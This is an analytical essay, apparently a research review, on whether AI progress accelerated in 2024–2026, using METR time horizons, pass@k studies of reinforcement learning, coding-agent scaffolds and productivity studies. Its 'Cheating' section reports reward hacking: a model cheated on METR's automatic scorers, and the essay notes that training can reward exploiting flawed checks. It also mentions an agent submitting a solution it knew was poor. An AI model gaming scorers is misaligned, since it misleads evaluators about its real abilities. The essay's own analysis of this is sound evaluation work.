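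Ord's figures come from one pair of models, and he acknowledged that a straight line cannot be right near 0% or 100%, though he found that curved fits gave the same overall result. A more serious problem is that the two gains are not separate, because the older model could not have used 30 times as many tokens productively without the training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this on a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by spending extra computation on finding the answers that the model itself rated as most probable. This added two points on an easier set of maths problems but gave no consistent gain on AIME problems, where reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 10% to 19%. Ord's percentages show where the final points appeared, but most of those points would disappear if either the training or the long answers were removed.

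Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes a different objection, that larger tasks naturally take more computation, just as they take a person more hours. Suppose a person costs $100 an hour, and a model completes a one-hour task for $5. If its successor completes a four-hour task for $20, the bill has quadrupled but the AI still costs 5% as much as the person, so the same improvement could happen again. If the successor needs $200, it costs half as much as the person, which leaves little room for another such increase. Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the cheaper, repeatable kind, but supported this with illustrative curves rather than measured costs.

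That objection does not invalidate Ord's numbers for the first reasoning models. Both models answered the same benchmark questions, so the extra tokens were a real increase in effort per task. The objection applies better to later growth in METR's time horizon, where the tasks got longer. Developers can also turn gains from long answers into training gains by running a model at great expense, keeping the answers that pass a check, and training the next model to reach them in fewer tokens. The high cost per answer in late 2024 was therefore not necessarily permanent.

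### The timing puzzle

If reasoning models caused the speed-up, the trend should have changed in September 2024, when o1-preview was released. The ECI's best-fitting break came five months earlier, and METR's original series gives a similar date. One analysis fitted two joined lines a few thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. The median break was in late April 2024, and half the breaks fell between late February and early May. The middle 90% ran from the start of 2023 to about 11 May 2024, so few of the fits put the break near o1-preview's release.

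A fitted break in spring 2024 is compatible with a change that began in September, because this kind of fit tends to place the break too early. The two fitted lines have to meet, so if progress jumped in September and then continued at a steeper rate, the second line can reach the higher level only by starting to climb before the jump. Epoch AI's separate ECI lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models show how large the error could be. The reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other in September 2024 and rises 8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, it meets the non-reasoning line about seven months earlier, in February 2024. Models released between February and September would pull the fitted break later if they were still on the old trend.

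The upper end of METR's resampled dates also falls within days of GPT-4o's release, so it may reflect the timing of the few releases. The same analyst fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, including models that had set no record. These lines fitted METR's data well too, as they did in Epoch AI's curve comparison.

Imprecision in the breakpoint still doesn't explain why non-reasoning models improved so much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model released in June 2024, roughly matched o1 on software tasks. The ECI gives a rough estimate of how much such models contributed to the speed-up. From February 2024 to February 2025, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points. By the end of that period, the fitted line for reasoning models had reached about 144, which was 17 points above the record a year earlier. The old pace would account for 6 to 8 of those points, leaving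 9 to 11 points of extra progress. Non-reasoning models alone achieved 3 to 5 of these extra points, or between a third and a half.

This count depends on its starting point. The record had barely moved in the year before February 2024, so some of the 11 points may have been catch-up. GPT-4.5, the last of the non-reasoning models, was probably also trained with more compute than the reasoning models of the time.

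The rest of the speed-up may have come from reinforcement learning on code and mathematics, which developers may have used before they applied reinforcement learning to long chains of working. *DeepSeekMath* shows that the method existed by February 2024. Some observers suspected that Anthropic had used something similar for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because it improved mostly in software engineering. If so, reinforcement learning explains more of the speed-up than reasoning models do. The evidence about Claude 3.5 Sonnet is circumstantial, though, because a good choice of training data could produce the same strengths.

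Better data is the other main candidate. Developers may have become more selective about their pretraining text and added more software engineering data. This would fit a gradual improvement across both kinds of model, but it is difficult to test because there is no public record of when any such changes happened. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method that trains models to give answers people prefer, is a poor candidate because OpenAI was already using it in 2022.

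The early breakpoint is therefore weak evidence against reasoning models being the main cause of the speed-up. The progress of non-reasoning models is better evidence that other factors also contributed.

### New abilities or old ones made reliable?

How far reasoning training can go depends partly on what it does to a model. It may create abilities the pretrained ("base") model lacked, or it may bring out abilities that were already there but rarely showed. The main tool for telling these apart is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then for that problem

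pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@256 is almost 100%. After reinforcement learning, it solves six of the problems 80% of the time and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 has risen to 48%, while its pass@256 has fallen to 60%. The trained model is far more useful when it has only one attempt, but it can solve fewer of the problems.

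*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared open models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. An early sign of the same effect had appeared in *DeepSeekMath*, where reinforcement learning made the most common answer correct more often but did not improve pass@k.

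Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses could explain this result, since a maths answer can be right for the wrong reasons. They read the working for the hardest solvable problems in one school-level benchmark and found that the base model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25. The coding results followed the same pattern, and guessing is very unlikely to get code through a full set of tests. The team also found that the base model assigned high probability to answers the trained model wrote, but checked only two problems.

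Yue and colleagues got a different result with distillation, which trains a model on the written solutions of a stronger one. A distilled model scored higher than its base model at every k they plotted. They concluded that distillation adds new patterns of reasoning, while the reinforcement learning they studied only makes existing ones more frequent.

Later work has complicated that conclusion. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found that the trained model could solve some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The trained model failed a larger number that the base model had solved, so the overall score fell. On this evidence, training does create some new ability, and the fall in pass@256 is a side effect of overtraining. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026),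 training helps if the model's most common answer is already right and does harm if the right answer is present but rare.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves small skills the base model already has, and that the model can then combine them into solutions it could not produce before. For example, a base model that gets each step of a 20-step problem right 60% of the time would solve the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so it would almost always fail a test that allows 256 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it solves the problem 36% of the time. The base model already had every skill it needed, but for practical purposes the ability to solve the whole problem is new. The distinction between making skills reliable and creating new ones therefore matters less as tasks get longer.

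Zhang and colleagues had the base model write AIME solutions, but replaced its next token with the trained model's choice wherever the two models' top choices differed. Replacing only about 4% of tokens in this way recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain in accuracy, with an uncertainty range from 77% to 109%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain alone. That is hard to explain unless the base model already had much of the ability.

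The same experiment also shows that training and answer length are closely connected. The few borrowed tokens nearly doubled the average length of the answers, from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200. Accuracy also improved without a loss of variety. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the fully trained model.

Cai and colleagues tried to push models past the limit that Yue and colleagues had found. They took problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on a small number of a teacher's solutions, and then ran reinforcement learning on problems near the limit. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had left it 0.5 points below. The teacher's solutions gave the model some successes to reinforce where every answer in a group would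 otherwise have failed. But the gain relied on a teacher, which fits the earlier finding that new patterns come from outside the model. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, so it would have to get such solutions from people or from expensive searches by its own model.

Almost all these studies used models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and results may change with scale. *LUMOS* (2026) found that reinforcement learning had a large advantage over training on worked examples at 7 billion parameters and a much smaller one at 32 billion. It interpreted the advantage as real capability at the smaller size and mostly more efficient sampling at the larger one. But the larger model already scored about 88% on the school-level problems used in the test, so there was little room for a lead. Frontier companies also train for longer and on tasks with many rounds of action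 and feedback, which Yue and colleagues named as a possible way past the limit.

If reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities, the base model sets a ceiling. Reasoning training should then produce a one-time gain, spread over however many years developers need to approach the ceiling, after which progress depends on better base models. Trained models were still well below the ceiling in tests by Yue and colleagues, where the base model's pass@256 remained more than 40 points above the trained model's pass@1 across six training algorithms. Each new base model would also raise the ceiling, so on this view, progress would eventually return to the pace of pretraining rather than stop.

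If the training creates new abilities, or combines small skills into long solutions, the base model's pass@256 is not a fixed limit on what the trained model can solve. Each round of training can enable the model to solve harder problems, and those successes can be used to train it in the next round. This would support a lasting change to a faster rate of progress. The pace would depend on whether developers can keep finding problems with checkable answers that the model solves occasionally, and on how much computation each gain requires.

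## What did coding agents add in 2025 and 2026?

Coding agents let reasoning models carry out long tasks on a computer, and people began using them far more from late 2025. The evidence for a second jump in capability at that time is weaker. Claude Mythos Preview was several months ahead of Anthropic's trend, but the best publicly available models stayed close to the trend they had followed since 2024. People are producing more code with agents, but the amount of finished software has so far increased much less.

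### How an agent works and how it learns

Suppose a customer reports that an online shop sometimes charges tax twice. A chatbot can suggest a correction, but a person has to find the faulty code, change it and check that the change works. A coding agent searches the project for the tax calculation, reads the relevant files and writes a short test that reproduces the double charge. It then edits the code and runs the test. If the test fails, the scaffold adds the error message to the text the model reads before choosing its next action.

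A coding agent can run its code and use the results to find mistakes that a reasoning model might miss when it can only reread what it wrote.

Developers train models for this by running reinforcement learning in simulated software environments. An environment is a sealed-off computer holding a project's code, the tools to work on it and an assignment. To build one, a developer can find a bug fix in an open-source project, restore the earlier code, and hide the tests that passed only after the fix. The model attempts the repair many times, a program runs the hidden tests on each result, and training makes the model more likely to use the commands from successful attempts.

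A single pass-or-fail result may be the only feedback the model gets on hundreds of commands. A successful attempt can include useless steps, which the training algorithm reinforces along with the good ones, and it can separate the two only over many attempts. But the model also gets practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which ordinary pretraining text offers little of because most published code is the finished version.

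Long tasks can also exceed the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. If each command and its output take up 2,000 tokens, a window of 200,000 tokens is full after 100 steps. The scaffold can then replace the earlier steps with a summary, though this may lose a detail that matters later. It can also have the model keep notes in a file, or start a second copy of the model (a subagent) to search the code and return only what it found.

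### Model or scaffold?

Companies have put a lot of work into scaffolds such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so part of the progress credited to models might come from the software around them. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this by keeping the model fixed and changing the scaffold.

METR normally uses two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is the plain agent loop. In Triframe, before each action, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated one. Codex is close to a plain loop with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code can also start subagents. Both products give the model much longer instructions, including to keep a to-do list.

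On its 2026 tasks, METR found no statistically significant difference in time horizon between Claude Opus 4.5 run in Claude Code and in ReAct, or between GPT-5 run in Codex and in Triframe. It compared them using the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the results and recalculates the time horizons for each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what would be expected if the two were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so the specialised product was, if anything, slightly worse.

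The specialised scaffolds may have needed more tokens, so METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, but the horizon barely changed. Some failures came from a mismatch between the products and the test. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once finished a four-step plan before noticing that its solution was poor, then submitted it anyway. People usually work alongside these products and would catch such errors, so the products may be more useful at work than in an unattended test. METR also thought that its versions of the products could be improved a little, and that OpenAI's coding-specific version of GPT-5 might do better in Codex, though probably not by more than a factor of two.

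Earlier METR trials with other models had also found no major advantage. Someone from METR added, in a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a post critical of the time horizon, that the organization had run similar checks on scaffolds from the research literature.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus credited much of the recent advance to code interpreters, automatic checking and scaffolds rather than to larger models. Agents do depend on tools, since a model that cannot run code cannot test it. But a plain loop with those tools did as well as Claude Code, and the time horizon METR measured with simple scaffolds rose from minutes to hours between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5. Most of that gain must have come from models getting better at using the loop. Marcus could still be right that size was not the main reason, because training in software environments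 can improve a model without making it larger.

### How steady gains can look sudden

A simple calculation shows why small improvements matter so much to an agent. If a task takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any failure ruins the task, then

chance of success = pⁿ, and the 50% horizon is n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success per step | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a 500-step job |
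|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 0.7% |
| 99.5% | 138 steps | 45 steps | 8% |
| 99.75% | 277 steps | 89 steps | 29% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 61% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon ten times longer, though it adds only 0.9 percentage points to the score on a test of single steps. The horizon roughly doubles each time the failure rate halves, so a failure rate that halves every seven months produces the steady exponential growth of METR's long-run trend.

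To a user, the same trend can feel like a jump. Suppose the 500-step job takes a person four hours, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes one hour. If the agent succeeds with probability s and a failed attempt leaves the whole job to be done, the expected time is 1 + 4·(1 − s) hours. Using the agent saves time only when s is above 25%. At 99.5% reliability per step, the expected time is 4.7 hours, so doing the job alone is faster. Halving the failure rate reduces the expected time to 3.9 hours, which makes the agent worth trying. At 99.9%, it is 2.6 hours. Many people could start saving time with agents within a few months of each other, even if the model improved at a steady rate.

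The calculation assumes that steps fail independently, at the same rate, and that no failure is recoverable. The last assumption does not hold for an agent that can correct its mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of them, its effective failure rate is 0.1%. This raises its horizon from 69 steps to 693 (ignoring the steps spent on repairs), even though its first attempts are no more accurate. Learning to run a test and read the error message can therefore lengthen the horizon as much as a large gain in first-attempt accuracy.

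If the failure rate is constant, the 50% horizon should also be ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1, times as long as the 80% horizon, whatever the value of p. Toby Ord found that a constant rate fitted METR's first results reasonably well, but Kwa and colleagues measured ratios of four to six. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's estimates for the model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. With a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be 93 minutes. METR's newer tasks gave 5 hours 20 minutes and 42 minutes, still a ratio of more than seven.

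A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* pointed out that the model had solved about a quarter of the tasks that take a person two to four hours, but about half of those that take four to 16 hours. With so few long tasks, some of this may be chance. But we would expect this pattern if a task's length matters less than whether it contains something the model cannot do. GPT-5 always passed some tasks and always failed others of similar length, which also fits this explanation. The step calculation helps explain why reliability matters, but it is a poor way to predict how often a particular agent will succeed.

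### Did a second jump begin with Opus 4.5?

Many developers describe the period from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 as a second leap. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that vendors' benchmarks, independent evaluations and practitioners' reviews all pointed to Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, as a step change for coding agents.

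In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed developers who had started using Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The tool's effect on the number of changes they saved to their projects levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 was released. Users of an older autocomplete tool, whose underlying model did not change during the study, showed no such rise. Demirer and colleagues concluded that better models, rather than practice with the tool, drove the increase. They also cited Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi (2026), who found that users of the coding tool Cursor sent agents 44% more messages per week after the releases of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, mostly for more complex tasks.

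However, the data on Claude Code end on 22 December 2025, about a month after Opus 4.5 came out. A study by He and colleagues, which runs to April 2026, points to a different conclusion. At the software company they studied, the share of code submissions labelled as AI-written rose from near zero to about 90%, most steeply after Opus 4.5. But individual developers' output kept growing as they used the tools more, and the company was expanding its use of Claude Code over the same months. The researchers also tested for an effect from an imaginary model release in August 2025 and found one as large as for the real releases. GPT-5 came out that month, which weakens the test, but the result still shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a better model from that of the company learning to use it.

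Spending rose quickly too. The writer Benjamin Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, which is 81-fold growth when annualised. He doubted this could last because he expected Anthropic to run short of computing power.

These figures measure use, which can grow much faster than capability (what a model can do in a test) or usefulness (the time or money it saves). At the company studied by He and colleagues, monthly spending on Claude Code per developer grew about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856, while code submissions per developer grew about 1.7-fold. The rise in spending doesn't imply a twentyfold gain in capability, because a modest gain can make many more jobs worth delegating, and price, habit and pressure from managers also affect use. Claims about usefulness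 inside Anthropic are hard to check from outside, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called the evidence on how much Mythos sped up research there "extremely limited".

The case for a jump in capability rests mainly on Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the model's gain on a capability index into time horizons and got about 2.86 doublings in the two months since Opus 4.6, which would have raised the horizon from 12 hours to 87. The 87 hours is an extrapolation. METR's own test found a horizon of at least 16 hours and could not reliably measure anything longer.

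Marcus replied that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI, which covers a broader range of tests. He relied on a graph by Ramez Naam, but according to Todd, Epoch AI had not published an official score for Mythos, and outsiders had placed it on the trend. Todd read the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, as showing that Mythos represented about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A reader of Todd's article objected that the two results were not independent, because both used Anthropic's published AECI scores.

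The choice of trend line may explain some of the disagreement, because part of Anthropic's faster progress was catching up with OpenAI. Anthropic's AECI trend up to Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which puts it about five months ahead. Claude Fable 5 is a better test of the industry's ECI trend than Mythos because Epoch AI scored it, and its score was close to the trend.

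Mythos's five-month lead over Anthropic's trend line could be a one-time jump or the start of a steeper slope. A commenter on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argued for a jump. Mythos belongs to a new class of model above Opus, presumably larger, and adding a larger class raises the index once. The next Opus model, 4.7, scored only about one point above the old trend, which suggested that Mythos had not sped up the rest of Anthropic's work. The commenter acknowledged that this argument would be weaker if Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on Mythos's output, since the Opus line might have fallen behind without it.

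Later data suggest a steeper trend at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that METR had seen results for three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. thezvi noted that the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up at Anthropic from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to 1.9 times. The Indian Express also reported that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This makes it harder to explain the whole period with one unusually large model, although size may still account for Mythos's initial lead.

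Even if Opus 4.5 followed the industry's existing trend, it could have felt like a leap to programmers because it made longer jobs worth giving to an AI.

### More code, but much less extra software

If agents had become useful enough to transform software development, the amount of finished software should also have risen. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, through three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; interactive agents, which work alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which take an assignment and return a proposed change.

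They matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier who never adopted it. Using the earlier year reduced the risk that the comparison group was privately using AI. The table shows the increase at each stage of production, from first to last, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request asks colleagues to accept changes into a project, and a release is a packaged version for users.

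| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3 times |

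People often adopt a tool just before a busy period, which could inflate all these figures. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two products without AI. GitHub's paid subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while commits rose 23% after people adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Even if the Docker rise were entirely due to timing, most of the 109% rise for interactive agents would remain.

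The release figures are less certain. They come from the minority of developers who had published releases before adopting a tool, and the effect of agents on releases grew gradually, so 30 weeks may be too short to see all of it. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while interactive use of OpenAI's Codex had almost no effect.

Consumer app use shows even less sign of a software boom. Releases of new apps accelerated sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store from mid-2025, and rose more mildly on Google Play. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four marketplaces studied. The added apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

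Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the work people still do at each stage. Their model combines what arrives from the stage before, X, with human effort, H. With the values they fitted to the autocomplete data, the usual form of such a function is

output of the next stage = (0.75·X^(−3) + 0.25·H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where X, H and output all equal 1 before AI. If the supply of code triples and people work no harder or faster, the next stage produces 53% more. With an unlimited supply of code it would still produce only 59% more, and each later stage shrinks the gain again. The model is highly simplified, as its designers acknowledge. It also predicts smaller gains in files, commits and pull requests than interactive agents actually delivered, which suggests that agents have begun to take over some of the later work too.

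He and colleagues observed this bottleneck at a mid-sized software firm, where the chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. Their records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

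AI use may not account for all of that. The researchers' preferred estimate, which compares each developer's change with colleagues' changes in the same month, is a factor of 1.46. Two stricter methods gave smaller and statistically weaker effects. The gains were also concentrated in newer code, where adopting AI was associated with 44% more pull requests, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in projects begun before 2022.

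Developers did not seem to be gaming the target by splitting up their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. But the number of pull requests each reviewer handled doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

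The firm had eased the bottleneck by letting AI check much of the code that AI wrote. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality showed no sign of a sudden fall. He and his colleagues could not measure slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain, or how much the additional code was worth to customers.

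## Could the speed-up be a product of the tests?

Flaws in the tests probably did not create the speed-up of 2024, but they make any single model's time horizon uncertain by a factor of two or more and the pace in 2026 hard to judge. A more serious doubt is how far the gains extend to other work, since they are clearest on tasks that a program can score.

An error in the tests can create a false speed-up only if it grows over time, because an error that affects every model equally leaves the growth rate unchanged. Suppose the true horizon doubles every seven months but the published one doubles every four. To account for the difference, the error would have to grow by a factor of about 3.8 in 18 months.

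### Too few hard tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks the model usually passes and some it usually fails. By early 2026, it was running out of tasks that models usually fail. The hardest tasks in its January 2026 set take a person about 30 hours. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. That leaves too few clear failures to narrow the interval for the model's horizon, which runs from 5 to 66 hours.

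METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 to 8 hours or 20 hours. The precision of a horizon depends on the number of tasks. Running each task more often would not improve it much, because repeated attempts usually give the same result. Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent, an AI would get the same result every time on about 60% of tasks, but the actual share was 83%.

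METR also corrected its analysis in March 2026, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. Becker was still quoting 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, but METR's published estimate in April was about 12 hours. A 20% reduction is a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress at recent rates, which is far too little to explain the speed-up.

Marcus pointed out that the tasks are too short only for measuring the horizon at a 50% success rate. They are still easily long enough at 80% or 95%. Using the 80% horizon partly avoids the problem, since Claude Mythos Preview's was only about four hours. But we can learn little from an 80% horizon about the longest tasks a model can sometimes do.

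Longer tasks would solve the problem, but paying people to attempt them is expensive. Lee noted that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR has typically used about four attempts per task, which would bring the minimum to about $32,000. Recruiting would also be hard, because few experienced programmers can take a month off work.

The shortage of hard tasks affects only the most recent part of the record. GPT-5 had a horizon of 3.6 hours when it came out in August 2025, and METR's newer set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The speed-up had begun more than a year before that release. The shortage is therefore a good reason to distrust claims of a second speed-up in 2026, but it can't explain the first.

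### How long do the tasks take people?

METR's scale also depends on how long its tasks take people, and many of those times are estimates. According to Fithian, METR relied on an expert's estimate for 29% of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 set.

Nathan Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* that the measured times are unreliable too, because they come from a very small and unrepresentative group of people, many of them METR's own peers. If those people were unusually fast, a "two-hour" task might take a typical programmer four hours. Every horizon would be too short by the same factor, but the slope would not change.

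*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such errors matter. The original analysis treats each human time as exact. Including the uncertainty in those times widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR also averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out the hours that other people spent without finishing. Accounting for those failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

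The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A change that small would keep a seven-month doubling time between about 6.3 and 7.7 months, so these errors can't make it look like four months.

METR may have used stronger people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested and would make the error grow with task length. Suppose the people timed on ten-minute tasks worked at the speed of a typical professional, while those timed on eight-hour tasks worked twice as fast. Going from a ten-minute horizon to an eight-hour one would look like 5.6 doublings but really be 6.6, so the true doubling time would be 15% shorter than the published one. This bias would hide some of the speed-up. Experts who guessed too high on the longest tasks would have the opposite effect, but their guesses would have to be nearly four times too high, with no such error on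 short tasks, to produce the whole drop in doubling time from seven months to four.

Fithian's reanalysis also estimated each AI's ability on a scale that does not require converting the result back into human hours. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons, so the rise in METR's chart does not depend much on the exact length assigned to each task. But both sets of estimates come from the same tasks, so their agreement does not show whether those tasks resemble real work.

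Witkin also criticised METR's tasks for being unlike real work, and quoted METR's own list of differences. A program can score every task, which rules out work that calls for value judgements. No task involves coordinating or competing with other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource or have severe consequences for a mistake. He concluded that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace human workers.

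That is a strong objection to reading a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do any 12-hour job. But it doesn't explain the speed-up by itself, because METR's tasks were just as artificial in 2023. They would exaggerate the change in pace only if AI had begun to improve faster on tidy, checkable tasks than on other work. There is reason to think it did, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains models on tasks whose results can be checked.

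### Cheating

An agent can sometimes pass an automatic scorer without doing the task as intended. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which the model had cheated. The lower figure would put the model slightly behind the older Claude Opus 4.6, and the higher one would put it about 22 times ahead. The two figures are 4.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress on any of METR's recent trends.

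Cheating could grow quickly enough to create a false speed-up, unlike most errors in the human times. A more capable agent is better at finding flaws in a scorer, and reinforcement learning can reward it for doing so if the training environments have similar flaws. METR can reduce the distortion by examining the attempts and publishing horizons under different scoring rules, as it did for this model. But this model's horizon depends so heavily on the rule that it can't help us decide whether progress sped up in 2026.

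### Training for what the tests reward

The ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index all show a speed-up in 2024. Epoch AI cautioned that these measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which AI companies have deliberately targeted and where a program can easily check the answer. The three may therefore share a bias, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they measured unrelated things.

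Suppose general ability rises by 8 points a year, and from 2024 a new kind of training adds 7 points a year on checkable tasks only. Two indexes built mostly from checkable tasks would both go from rising 8 points a year to rising about 15. Their agreement would confirm only that models improved faster on checkable tasks.

This objection has two versions. In one, companies train on problems so similar to the benchmarks that scores rise without the models getting better at programming. In the other, the models do get better at programming and mathematics, but this is mistaken for a speed-up in AI generally.

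Results outside the usual benchmarks count against the first version. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models the volunteers' optimised program and up to $10,000 each to improve it. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, both from 2025, made no real progress. The newer GPT-5.5 made the program about 1% faster, and Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster.

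These gains are small. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, and found that agents do worse relative to people as budgets grow and the problems get harder. Even the best agent was more cost-effective than people only for budgets of up to about $3,300. But the newer models made real improvements to a program that skilled people had already optimised heavily, which is hard to explain by familiarity with benchmarks alone.

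The second version is harder to dismiss. WeirdML V2, the one measure on which Epoch AI found no speed-up, tests models under conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The horizon also works less well outside software. Fithian cited studies of video understanding and of a broad range of economically useful tasks in which the time a task takes a person poorly predicted whether an AI could do it. Without that link, "a two-hour horizon" has no clear meaning for such work, and we cannot assume that METR's doubling time applies to it.

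A broader index would not fully solve the problem either. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing scale of AI capability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. Each scale's results depend on what its tests happened to measure. On this view, even "general ability rises by 8 points a year" partly reflects the choice of tests.

### METR's harder tests

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update on public models, by Kinniment and colleagues, that addressed several of these complaints. Its new set of tasks, TH2, includes work that takes people much longer than anything in the earlier sets. The reported doubling time was about 3.6 months, which means the horizon grows about tenfold a year.

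This falls between the two recent figures from the January tasks, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It is almost the same as the 109 days METR found for the period since 2024 on its original 2025 tasks. The trend continued on a new and harder set of tasks, which is good evidence that the ceiling did not cause it. If the old tasks had produced the fast growth, the new set would probably have shown slower growth.

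It is weaker evidence on other points. The longer a task, the more METR has to rely on estimates of how long people would take. Fithian also warned that the relationship between human time and difficulty may change on longer tasks. If tasks of 50 and 200 hours turned out to be about equally hard for an AI, as those of 2 and 30 minutes nearly are, a model could move from 50-hour to 200-hour tasks with little real improvement, and progress would appear to speed up.

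METR's update also included open-ended tasks from AI research that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

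A likely reason is that no program can score this kind of work for reinforcement learning. Experts may disagree about how good an evaluation is, and it may take months to learn whether it measured anything important. Research directions are hard to judge for the same reasons. Training can still use human ratings, but they cost more and are less reliable than test results.

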